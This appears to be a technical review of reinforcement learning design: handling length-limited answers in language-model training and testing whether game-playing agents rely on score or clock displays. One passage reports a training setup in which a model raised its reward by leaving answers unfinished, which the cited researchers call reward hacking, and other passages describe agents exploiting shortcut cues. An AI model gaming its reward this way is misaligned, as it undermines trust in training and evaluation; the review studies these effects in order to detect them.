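Suppose a model writes three correct answers, two wrong ones and three that are cut off at the length limit. If the cut-off answers get a reward of 0, the mean reward is 0.375, and a cut-off answer has the same advantage as a wrong one, −0.77.

The algorithm can instead mask the cutoffs, which means setting their advantage to 0 so that they do not directly change the model. It can still count them in the group's mean and standard deviation, or it can leave them out. Leaving them out reduces the group to five answers with a mean of 0.6:

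| Treatment of the three cutoffs | Correct | Wrong | Cut off | Sum over the five finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as 0 | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 | +2.32 |
| Mask, but count in the group | +1.29 | −0.77 | 0 | +2.32 |
| Mask and leave out of the group | +0.82 | −1.22 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows how strongly training favours finishing. In the first two rows, finished answers gain overall, and in the first row training also directly discourages cutoffs. In the third row, the gains and losses cancel, so training favours correct answers over wrong ones but does not encourage finishing.

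Leaving out the answers that hit the limit can also prevent the model from learning from a correct one. If one answer is correct and the other seven are cut off, the correct answer has an advantage of +2.65 when the cutoffs count as 0. If the cutoffs are left out, the correct answer is the only one in its group, so its reward equals the group average and its advantage is 0.

### Why accuracy can rise without better reasoning

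He and colleagues show that if cutoffs earn 0, the average reward on a question is a product:

average reward = (share of answers that finish) × (accuracy of those that finish).

In the example, the average reward is 5/8 × 3/5 = 3/8, or 0.375. If the model shortened its answers so that all eight finished but only four were correct, the average reward would rise to 0.5, even though the accuracy of finished answers would fall from 60 to 50 percent.

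They saw something similar when they trained a model with 7 billion parameters under a limit of about 8,000 tokens. At first, around 40 percent of the answers hit the limit. During the first 100 training steps, overall accuracy rose mainly because fewer answers hit the limit, while the accuracy of finished answers fell sharply. The accuracy of finished answers then began to recover slightly. Harder questions tend to need longer answers, so as more of those answers finished, they may have lowered the average. The fall therefore does not prove that the model reasoned worse.

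*PAEC* (2026), which proposes a training method for reasoning models, describes its length limit as an implicit selection pressure against very long answers. About a tenth of the answers hit the 3,072-token limit at first, and the share fell during training.

The pressure to stay within a length limit can distort experiments on other questions. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning removes a verbal marker seeded in a model by fine-tuning. In the first test, about half of the model's answers hit the limit of 3,072 tokens, so the marker might have disappeared only because it occurred in long answers. The researchers repeated the test with a limit of 8,192 tokens, which 23.3 percent of the answers still reached. After 400 steps, the marker's rate among finished answers had fallen to 0.0003 times its original value, while accuracy had risen from 43.9 to 68.2 percent.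 The researchers concluded that training penalised the marker itself as well as length.

Answers can get longer during training even under a length limit. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), models trained on legal and financial questions went from about 1,900 and 2,400 tokens per answer to about 4,900, just below the cap of 5,000. By the end, the cap was cutting off 35 to 96 percent of answers, depending on the run. A likely reason is that a grader can give an unfinished legal answer credit for the points already made, whereas a mathematics checker needs the final result.

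### Masking the cutoffs

*DAPO* reports that masking cut-off responses, with no other change to plain GRPO, raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME competition from 30 to 36 percent. The paper argues that penalising sound reasoning only for its length gives the model a misleading signal about whether the reasoning was valid.

He and colleagues tested both kinds of mask under the 8K limit and adopted neither. When they left cutoffs out of the group, finished answers became more accurate, but the share of cutoffs rose steadily and overall training accuracy fell. They regard this as a form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better. Based on the advantages in the example, this may happen because the model loses 1.22 for a wrong answer and nothing for one that never finishes. The mask that still counts cutoffs in the group gave results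 between those of the first mask and no mask, which is consistent with the sums in the table.

All three treatments reached the same accuracy on AIME 2024 when tested with a 32K-token limit, but the model trained without a mask needed far fewer tokens. In the researchers' main training run, which also used no mask, the 8K stage cut the average answer from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 with comparable accuracy.

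The model could also learn to write long answers again. In a separate comparison, the researchers trained one model with a 16K limit throughout and another with an 8K limit for 540 steps, then raised the second model's limit to 16K. Its answers grew longer and more accurate as soon as the limit rose. Both models finished at about 60 percent on AIME 2024, and starting with the shorter limit saved about 100 hours of training over 1,000 steps.

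Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, compared training with and without masking at four successive limits. Masking helped notably at 8K, where about 30 percent of answers were too long at first. It helped less at 16K and made almost no difference at 24K. At 32K it did harm:

| Test | Masked, 32K allowed in testing | Not masked, 32K | Masked, 64K | Not masked, 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
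| AIME 2024 | 70.2 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 73.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 64.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 52.0 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 54.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 45.1 | 48.0 | 45.7 | 48.7 |

The model trained without masking did better in all eight comparisons, even when the test allowed twice the length allowed in training. But the table compares only two trained models, and the differences on AIME are small. According to Liu and colleagues, an AIME 2024 score averaged over 64 answers per problem has a standard deviation of 0.7 points from sampling alone. The gap of about 3 points on the newer programming test is more convincing.

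Raising the length limit also changes which answers it cuts off. In training runs that started from Qwen3-8B and its base version, masking cut-off answers helped substantially at a limit of 8K tokens but much less at 20K, where many of those answers were repeating themselves and showed no sign of ending. A shorter limit cuts off more answers that would have reached a result, and these are the mistakes that masking is meant to correct.

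This does not explain why the two teams disagree about 8K, since He and colleagues had more cutoffs than Liu and colleagues and still saw no benefit. The result may depend on the starting model, which differed between the teams, and on how the mask treats the group average.

Liu and colleagues agree that a short first stage is useful. Their 8K stage lowered the model's score on AIME 2025 from 48.4 to 44.6, but the model then reached 56.7 at 16K, compared with 51.8 for a model that skipped the 8K stage. They suspect that the short limit forces the model to compress reasoning it had copied from a much larger model, and that the more compact style helps once a longer limit leaves room for harder problems.

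### A penalty that grows near the limit

A hard limit treats all finished answers alike, then removes the whole reward at the next token. *DAPO* adds a graded penalty to the reward for correctness, so that the model gets some warning. For an answer of length |y|, the penalty is

- 0, if |y| ≤ L_max − L_cache
- ((L_max − L_cache) − |y|)/L_cache, if |y| is between L_max − L_cache and L_max
- −1, if |y| > L_max.

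The researchers set L_max to 20,480 tokens and L_cache to 4,096, so the penalty starts at 16,384:

| Length in tokens | Correct answer earns | Wrong answer earns |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 or less | 1 | −1 |
| 18,432 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 20,480 | 0 | −2 |

A correct answer always earns more than a wrong one, and a shorter correct answer can earn more than a longer one. If answers that are cut off are also masked, only the sloping part of the penalty matters, because a masked answer has no direct effect on training, whatever its reward.

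Adding the penalty raised the AIME 2024 score from 38 to 41. The paper averages over 32 answers per problem. Liu and colleagues report a standard deviation of 1.2 points for such an average on their own model. If the same figure applies here, chance could plausibly explain the 3-point gain but is very unlikely to explain the earlier 6-point gain from masking. Neither comparison shows how much the score would vary between training runs.

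### Estimating what an unfinished answer is worth

In games and robot simulations, partial-episode bootstrapping corrects for an outside time limit by adding the estimated value of the last state. GRPO has no value network to supply this estimate. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on a language model of that name, describes a training method that does have one, so its researchers could use nearly the same correction:

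reward = V(s_T) if the answer hits the limit, and R otherwise.

V(s_T) is the value network's estimate for the text written so far. Suppose the network estimates a 0.5 chance of success after the question and 0.6 when the answer hits the limit. Without discounting, the advantage at the first token is the final reward minus 0.5. Treating the cutoff as a reward of 0 makes the advantage −0.5, while using V(s_T) instead makes it +0.1, so training encourages reasoning that was going well.

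The researchers report that training stays stable even when 20 percent of answers hit the limit, and that the benefit is greatest on competition-level problems, which need the longest reasoning. But the estimate at the limit is hard to verify. The network gets no data from beyond the limit, and an answer normally has only one starting point, so designers cannot vary it as they can in a simulation.

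*Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) uses estimates to update the policy from unfinished answers, which makes better use of the hardware. It updates the value network only once an answer is complete and the true reward is known, so that the network isn't trained on its own estimates.

The comparison with games is imperfect in other ways. A robot stopped after 300 steps keeps the reward for those steps, whereas an unfinished solution usually earns nothing, so the mistake is larger. However, a language model can read everything it has written, so it can learn to finish in time without a countdown if the limit stays the same throughout training.

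### Agents with a limited number of turns

An agent that uses tools works in turns. In each turn, it runs a search or a piece of code, reads the result and decides what to do next. Designers usually limit the number of turns as well as tokens. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) treats the turn limit as part of the task and evaluates agents with Pass@(K,T), which varies both the number of attempts (K) and the number of turns allowed in each attempt (T).

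Whether a cutoff hides the result depends on what the checker examines. In *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026), an episode ends when the agent reports finishing or runs out of turns, and tests then check the state of the environment. An agent that has repaired a file can pass even if it never reports finishing. The reward therefore correctly reflects what the agent achieved, but it gives no credit for nearly complete work.

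If a search agent is cut off before it answers, there is nothing to check. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) gives such a run a reward of −α, counts this in the group average and then masks the run. The penalty still affects training because it lowers the average against which the other runs are compared. Suppose α were 1, wrong answers earned 0, and a group of eight runs had three correct answers, two wrong answers and three cutoffs. The mean reward would be 0, so correct answers would get an advantage of +1.15 and wrong answers would get 0. Training would then no longer discourage wrong answers.

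*Video-o3* (2026), which trains an agent to look for clues in long videos, also masks runs that exceed the turn or token limit while counting them in the group. It takes this approach from an earlier visual-search agent that was trained with at most six turns. In testing, that agent used tens of turns, and its accuracy rose with more turns. This suggests that a model need not learn to stay within a training limit if it is not penalised for reaching it.

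Penalising a long run can also teach an agent to avoid multi-turn work. *SimpleTIR* (2025) points out that when a run fails in its last turns, a single negative reward also counts against the good turns before them, which drives the policy towards safer single-turn answers. It discards any run containing a turn that produced neither a complete block of code nor a final answer, though this addresses a different failure from reaching a turn limit.

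A designer can also make sure that a run ends with an answer to check instead of a cutoff. *Neos* (2026) removes its search agent's tools on the last of 50 turns and instructs the agent to give the best answer its evidence supports. The agent does not need to follow a countdown on earlier turns.

### When shorter answers are the goal

A robot that walks for longer is usually better, but a language model that reaches the same answer in half the tokens saves time and money. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) rewards only correct answers within a length threshold, as Li and colleagues' budgeted reward does. An ordinary cutoff imposes the same rule on checkable questions by accident, but here the designer chooses the threshold to get the length they want and accepts that the model may fail on problems that need more tokens.

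Other designs reward brevity separately, and their results depend on how they combine that reward with the one for correctness. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) found that adding a length term to the task reward consistently reduced task performance, whatever the term's weight, while multiplying the two allowed performance to keep improving. One advantage of multiplication is that a wrong answer with a task reward of 0 earns 0 however short it is, whereas an added bonus rewards brevity even when the answer is wrong.

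*Anti-Length Shift* (2026) applies length pressure only to questions the model already solves reliably. When every answer in a group is correct, all the advantages would normally be 0 and the model would learn nothing, so the method cuts off any answer that is unusually long for the group. If it cuts off one of eight answers and that answer now earns 0, its advantage becomes −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38 each. If even one answer in the group is wrong, the method cuts nothing, so the model can still use long reasoning on problems it has not mastered.

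## Testing whether an agent depends on a display

It is hard to tell whether an agent that plays from images uses the score or the clock, because an agent that reads the score may press the same buttons as one that watches the enemies. Researchers usually begin with a saliency map. They can then edit the screen a trained agent sees, or train a new agent without the display.

### What a saliency map measures

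Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, introduced a kind of map that several later studies adopted. They blur a small patch of the latest frame and record how much the policy network's output changes. The output is one number per action, called a logit, and raising an action's logit makes that action more likely. If the blur changes the logits from u to u′, the saliency of the patch is

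S = ½‖u − u′‖²,

which is half the sum of the squared changes. Repeating this every five pixels gives a map of the whole image.

High saliency means that the patch affects the logits, but the agent's choice of action may stay the same. Here are three possible results for an agent with two actions:

| Logits before the blur | Logits after | Saliency | Probability of the first action |
|---|---|---|---|
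| (5, 0) | (7, 2) | 4 | 99.3%, then 99.3% |
| (5, 0) | (3, 0) | 2 | 99.3%, then 95.3% |
| (0.2, 0) | (−0.2, 0) | 0.08 | 55.0%, then 45.0% |

The patch with the highest saliency has no effect on behaviour, while the one with the lowest changes which action is more likely.

Greydanus and colleagues also draw a second map for the agent's value estimate. A score display that stands out only on that map may have influenced training, but it doesn't directly affect play, because their agents choose actions with the policy.

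### Hint pixels

To check the method, Greydanus and colleagues built agents whose shortcut they already knew. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of the screen in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. The brightest pixel showed which action an expert agent was most likely to take. They then trained new agents to predict the expert's actions, so an agent could succeed by reading the hint and ignoring the game. They trained control agents the same way, but with random hint pixels.

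After 3 million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play. The saliency maps differed clearly in all three games, and the hint pixels stood out in the maps of the agents that could use them.

The maps also helped non-experts. Thirty-one students watched videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. The share who judged the control agent's strategy more robust rose from 35.5 to 58.1 percent. Some of the improvement may have come from watching a second time.

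This shows that a saliency map can reveal a very strong dependence when the researcher knows where to look. The hint indicated the right action in every frame, but a score display is a much weaker clue, and its saliency is harder to interpret.

### Explanations that nobody tested

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers to see how researchers had used saliency maps. Eleven of the papers made a total of 46 claims about agents' behaviour. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three came with further evidence.

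The researchers tested two of those three claims by editing the game. In Ms. Pac-Man, they placed an extra pellet beside a route the agent knew from training, and the agent went past without collecting it. In Space Invaders, they turned the enemy formation upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left as before and failed to clear it. To test the third claim, that an agent playing Seaquest had not learned to surface when its oxygen was low, they watched more games and found that suffocation was the main cause of death.

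One of the untested claims concerned a score display. Zahavy, Ben-Zrihem and Mannor noted in 2016 that a Breakout player who clears the wall gets a second, identical wall, so only the score distinguishes the two screens. Their maps highlighted the score, and they suggested training an agent without the score pixels.

Atrey and colleagues also object to how the maps are made. Blurring part of the screen produces an image the game could never show, and the network's response to it may reveal little about normal play. They recommend changing the game's state instead and letting the game draw the new screen.

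### Four false scores in Amidar

They applied this to Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man in which the player has to cover a grid of paths while avoiding enemies. Their agent's maps often highlighted the score as strongly as the player's figure. Because the game is deterministic, one possible explanation was that the agent had memorised which action to take at each score, like the score-based runner in the ten-step level.

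Atrey and colleagues used a version of Amidar with an editable state and altered the displayed score in four ways. They averaged 50 samples for each alteration over the first 1,000 steps of play. If the agent died earlier, they carried its last reward forward and set the saliency to zero. They then measured how closely changes in reward matched changes in the saliency of the score, both relative to normal play:

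| Alteration | Displayed score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic reset | Set to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 |
| Random values | A new number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 |
| Fixed value | One number from 0 to 200 for the whole game | 0.041 |
| Countdown | Starts at 3,000 and falls by 1 to 20 at each step | 0.119 |

All four alterations changed the reward over time, usually because the agent died early. Atrey and colleagues single out the two without a consistent order, the periodic reset and the random values, as degrading performance. The saliency of the score stayed close to its normal pattern throughout, so the maps were of almost no use for telling which alterations were harmful.

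Even the largest correlation accounts for less than 8 percent of the variation. The rule for early deaths may have produced some of that correlation, since a death changes both the reward and the saliency. Atrey and colleagues write that only one correlation was statistically significant, but in their table, every correlation was significant except the one for the fixed value. The correlations for the blur-based maps were between −0.10 and −0.02.

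The results are evidence against a strict lookup table. An agent that chose its actions from the score alone would repeat one action whenever the score was fixed, and it would have no entry for 3,000 at the start of a game. The fixed score and the countdown should therefore have done at least as much harm as the random values. The agent did depend on the display in some way, because the edits changed its reward. Perhaps it combined the score with what it saw on the grid, or sudden jumps in the digits disrupted it. The experiment does not distinguish between these possibilities. It also seems to have used a single trained agent, so the 50 samples do not show whether another training run would give the same result.

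### Saliency from a nearby object

A saliency map can also highlight a display because something important is next to it. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added up the saliency of each object on the screen and compared four ways of calculating it. In their own version of Pong, three of the methods, including the blur, gave the agent's score much more saliency than the fourth, which traces the output back through the network layer by layer. They suggest that when the agent's paddle moves near the top wall, where the score appears, some of the paddle's saliency falls on the score.

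A blur centred on the score can also smear a paddle several pixels away. In the formula of Greydanus and colleagues, the blur keeps 61 percent of its full strength 5 pixels from its centre and 14 percent at 10 pixels, in an image only 80 pixels wide.

Beylier and colleagues also edited the screen in Breakout, using ten agents for each of four learning algorithms. Changing the score display and the wall above it had no measurable effect on any algorithm. Recolouring the bricks reduced the scores of DQN and a related algorithm, QR-DQN, almost to zero, but hardly affected A2C and PPO. This matched the saliency maps, where the bricks accounted for about 60 percent of the saliency for DQN and QR-DQN and 20 percent for A2C and PPO.

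The wall served as a control because it made the edited area about as large as the bricks. However, the edit appears to have changed only colours. If so, the digits still showed the correct score, and an agent could have kept using them.

### Blanking a display or showing a false value

Covering the display with a black rectangle is the simplest edit, but the agent may never have seen one there. If its return drops, the agent may have relied on the displayed number, or the unfamiliar image may have disrupted the network.

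A plausible false value avoids most of this problem, because the digits look normal and only their relation to the rest of the screen is wrong. It also allows a specific prediction. In the ten-step level, the score-based runner jumps when the counter reads 3 or 7. If the display shows two points too many, the counter reads 3 when the runner has covered only one square. The score-based runner should then jump on flat ground, stay where it is, and repeat this until time runs out. A runner that responds to the hurdles should still finish. An error at the predicted place is much better evidence that the agent depends on the display than a lower score is.

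A test with only one false value can mislead, however. If the display is four points too high, it shows 7 when the runner reaches the first hurdle, and the score-based runner happens to jump at the right moment. Tests should therefore use several false values.

Some technical details can also spoil the result:

- If the agent sees several frames at once, editing only the newest one creates a sudden change in the digits, which may look like a scoring event.
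- Editing the score in the emulator's memory can change the measured reward as well as the screen, so it is safer to edit the image.
- An agent with memory may remember the earlier score. Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated edits would not work well on such agents.

Another useful test is to show the agent recorded frames, with and without the edit, and count how often its preferred action changes. In live play, one wrong turn can lead to an early death, so the total score may exaggerate a small dependence. Recorded frames avoid this problem but do not show which changed actions would have mattered.

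### Editing the input or training a new agent

Editing a trained agent's screen tests whether that agent uses the display. Training a new agent without the display tests whether an agent can learn the task from everything else. The two tests can disagree:

| | New agent does as well without the display | New agent does worse without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained agent fails after the edit | It used a shortcut it did not need | The display probably carries information that the task or the training needs |
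| Trained agent is unaffected | No sign of dependence | The display may have helped learning without affecting the final policy |

The agents trained on Pong with an added counter belong in the top left cell.

A new agent can also make up for missing information by finding other cues. *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents trained on six Atari games with parts of every frame masked. On a scale where random play scores 0 and an ordinary agent scores 1, agents that saw only the regions judged relevant from human play averaged 1.10, which is not clearly different from 1. With the masks inverted, the average was still 0.68, and in Freeway the choice of mask made little difference. A good result after retraining therefore does not prove that the original agent ignored the hidden region.

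Training an agent on the display alone, as in the Sonic experiment, tests only whether the agent can learn from the display. An agent that sees the whole screen may still use something else.

### Tests for each channel

A suitable edit depends on what the signal normally tells the agent:

| Channel | What to alter | What dependence looks like | What else could explain a drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Show the digits from a different moment of play | The agent takes the action that belongs to the displayed score | Unfamiliar images, or a jump in the digits that resembles scoring |
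| Lives | Show more or fewer lives than remain | The agent takes more risks when it seems to have lives to spare | A sensible response to false information, since the best level of risk can depend on the lives left |
| Clock | Freeze the clock or shift it by a few seconds | The agent jumps at its usual clock reading, although the enemy comes earlier or later | A real deadline, for which the agent needs the correct time |
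| Episode end | Train new agents with the end signal hidden, or with episodes of equal length | Agents that learned without a reward no longer learn the task | Poor value estimates, or fewer attempts because each episode takes longer |

Testing for dependence on the episode end requires a new training run because a trained policy does not receive the end signal as an input. A second test keeps the signal and replaces the reward with a constant, as in the Hopper experiment. The constant-clock test in RL Baselines3 Zoo is an example of the third row.

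For life icons and gauges, the result can also depend on the agent's discount factor. In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained PPO agents with different discount factors. In Breakout, the agents' saliency maps were mainly on the ball at γ = 0.9, on both the ball and the number of lives at 0.99, and mainly on the number of lives at 0.9999. A reward 100 steps away has a weight of 0.00003 at γ = 0.9, 0.37 at 0.99 and 0.99 at 0.9999, so only the agents with higher discount factors have much reason to take the last life into account. An agent with a low discount factor may therefore show no dependence on a display that an agent with a higher one would depend on.

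### Agents also fail when a game gets easier

Deep reinforcement learning agents are so sensitive to changes that a drop in score means little without a comparison. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, introduced HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variants of Atari games. Most variants simplify the game or should leave its difficulty unchanged. The researchers tested trained agents on 32 variants of 17 games without further training.

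They also recruited people, who practised an original game for 10 to 15 minutes and then played both the original and one variant. The final data covered 128 people and 15 games. People did better on the variant in 13 of the games. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half its performance in 10 of them. The table shows typical scores on the original game, followed by the variant:

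| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo, no enemies or falling coconuts | 9,669, then 19 | 13,525, then 0 | 6,244, then 0 | 460, then 2,431 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 27, then 0 | 31, then 8 | 33, then 35 | 18, then 36 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 5,916, then 268 | 1,836, then 0 | 951, then 0 | 2,626, then 12,192 |
| Pong, opponent stands still after each return | 19, then −15 | 18, then −15 | 9, then 6 | −15, then −12 |

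None of the 32 variants alters a score, life or clock display, so these results are not evidence that agents depend on one. The wider collection includes some variants that come closer to this, but the researchers did not evaluate them. One recolours the on-screen information in Frostbite, which would leave the digits readable. Others give the player unlimited lives or time, which changes the rules as well.

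A test that edits the score display needs a control, because an unfamiliar image can itself lower an agent's score. In River Raid, changing only the colours cut PPO's score from 16,186 to 368, below the 1,476 that random play earned on the same variant. If an edit to the score display had caused that drop, a researcher could easily have concluded that the agent was reading the digits. Testing an edit of similar size elsewhere on the screen would help rule out a general sensitivity to unfamiliar images.

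The result can also depend on the particular replacement. When Blüml and colleagues made every brick in Breakout red, DQN averaged 144, compared with 123 on the original game. Beylier and colleagues also recoloured the bricks but found near-total failure. The two groups used different trained agents, and the new colours may also have looked different after the software converted the screen to greyscale.

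### What hiding a display can take away

Some displays, such as the oxygen gauge in Seaquest, contain information that the agent needs and cannot get elsewhere, so hiding a display is not always a good remedy when tests show that an agent depends on it.

Suppose a full tank lasts 100 steps and the agent has neither a gauge nor a memory. A full tank and an almost empty one can then look the same, so the agent can do little better than surface with some fixed probability at each step. To run out of air on only 1 percent of dives, it must surface with a probability of about 0.045 per step, since 0.955¹⁰⁰ is about 0.01. Its dives would last 22 steps on average, while an agent that could see the gauge could stay down for nearly 100. Short dives can also lose rescued divers, because the game takes one away when the submarine surfaces with fewer than six.

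An agent with memory could count the steps since it last surfaced, but only after learning to do so. An agent that sees only the last four frames, about a quarter of a second of play, couldn't keep such a count.

Hiding the gauge in a test may not reveal this harm if the agent has not yet learned to use the gauge. In *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), only one of the agents compared on Seaquest, Mask A3C, learned to refill its oxygen. Hiding the gauge from the others might not lower their scores, because they already ignored it. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that the gauge was unnecessary and remove it from later training, which would prevent better agents from learning to surface.

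Saliency can also mislead here. Guo and colleagues found that the gauge stood out in saliency maps for Seaquest agents with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.9999. With a factor of 0.9, a nearby enemy stood out instead, and the agent scored 15 percent more than with the default of 0.99. They suggest that the gauge distracted the more far-sighted agents from an immediate threat. This result does not show that an agent would do better without a gauge, since a stronger player would watch for enemies and still need to know when to surface.

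HackAtari has a Seaquest variant in which the gauge stays full, but the air never runs out either, so an agent that ignores the gauge loses nothing. A better test would change only the display. If the gauge always looks full while the real supply runs down, an agent that relies on it should suffocate. If the gauge looks almost empty while the tank is full, the same agent should surface unnecessarily. Neither edit should affect an agent that times its dives in some other way.

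Designers can also keep a cue but make it less reliable during training, though this too can lower performance. Beylier and colleagues trained a simulated arm to press one of four coloured buttons. With fixed buttons, the agents relied mainly on the arm's position. When the buttons moved at random during training, agents used the image of the buttons more, but their average score was −4.5, compared with 76.4 for agents trained with fixed buttons. The task was harder with moving buttons, so the difference in scores does not measure how much performance the agents lost by giving up the shortcut.

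Hiding a gauge from a learned reward model has fewer drawbacks, because the designer can mask it in the reward model's input images and leave it visible to the policy.
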